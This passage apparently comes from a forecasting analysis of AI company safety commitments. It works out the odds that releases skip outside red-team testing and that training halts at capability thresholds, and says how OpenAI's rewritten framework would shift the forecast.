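One missed test would not refute the red-teaming forecast. If each release has an 85% chance of outside testing, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the next three goes without it and a 6% chance that two or more do. Two misses in three would therefore mean the estimate was too high. The calculation assumes that the releases are independent. If a new law led all three companies to drop outside testing at once, for example, the forecast would fail for a reason the calculation leaves out.

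The forecast of a 13% chance of a full halt per case would look too low if companies completely stopped training in two of the next three threshold cases, since the chance of that would be about 5%. An estimate that is too high would take much longer to detect. Even if 13% is right, there is a 25% chance of seeing no full halt in ten cases.

OpenAI's rewritten framework could provide some evidence sooner. The forecast should rise if the framework keeps the word "halt", specifies how strong the safeguards must be and lets someone outside the company's leadership decide when the threshold applies. If it drops the halt, the forecast no longer applies to OpenAI, and the claim sheet should record the promise as withdrawn.
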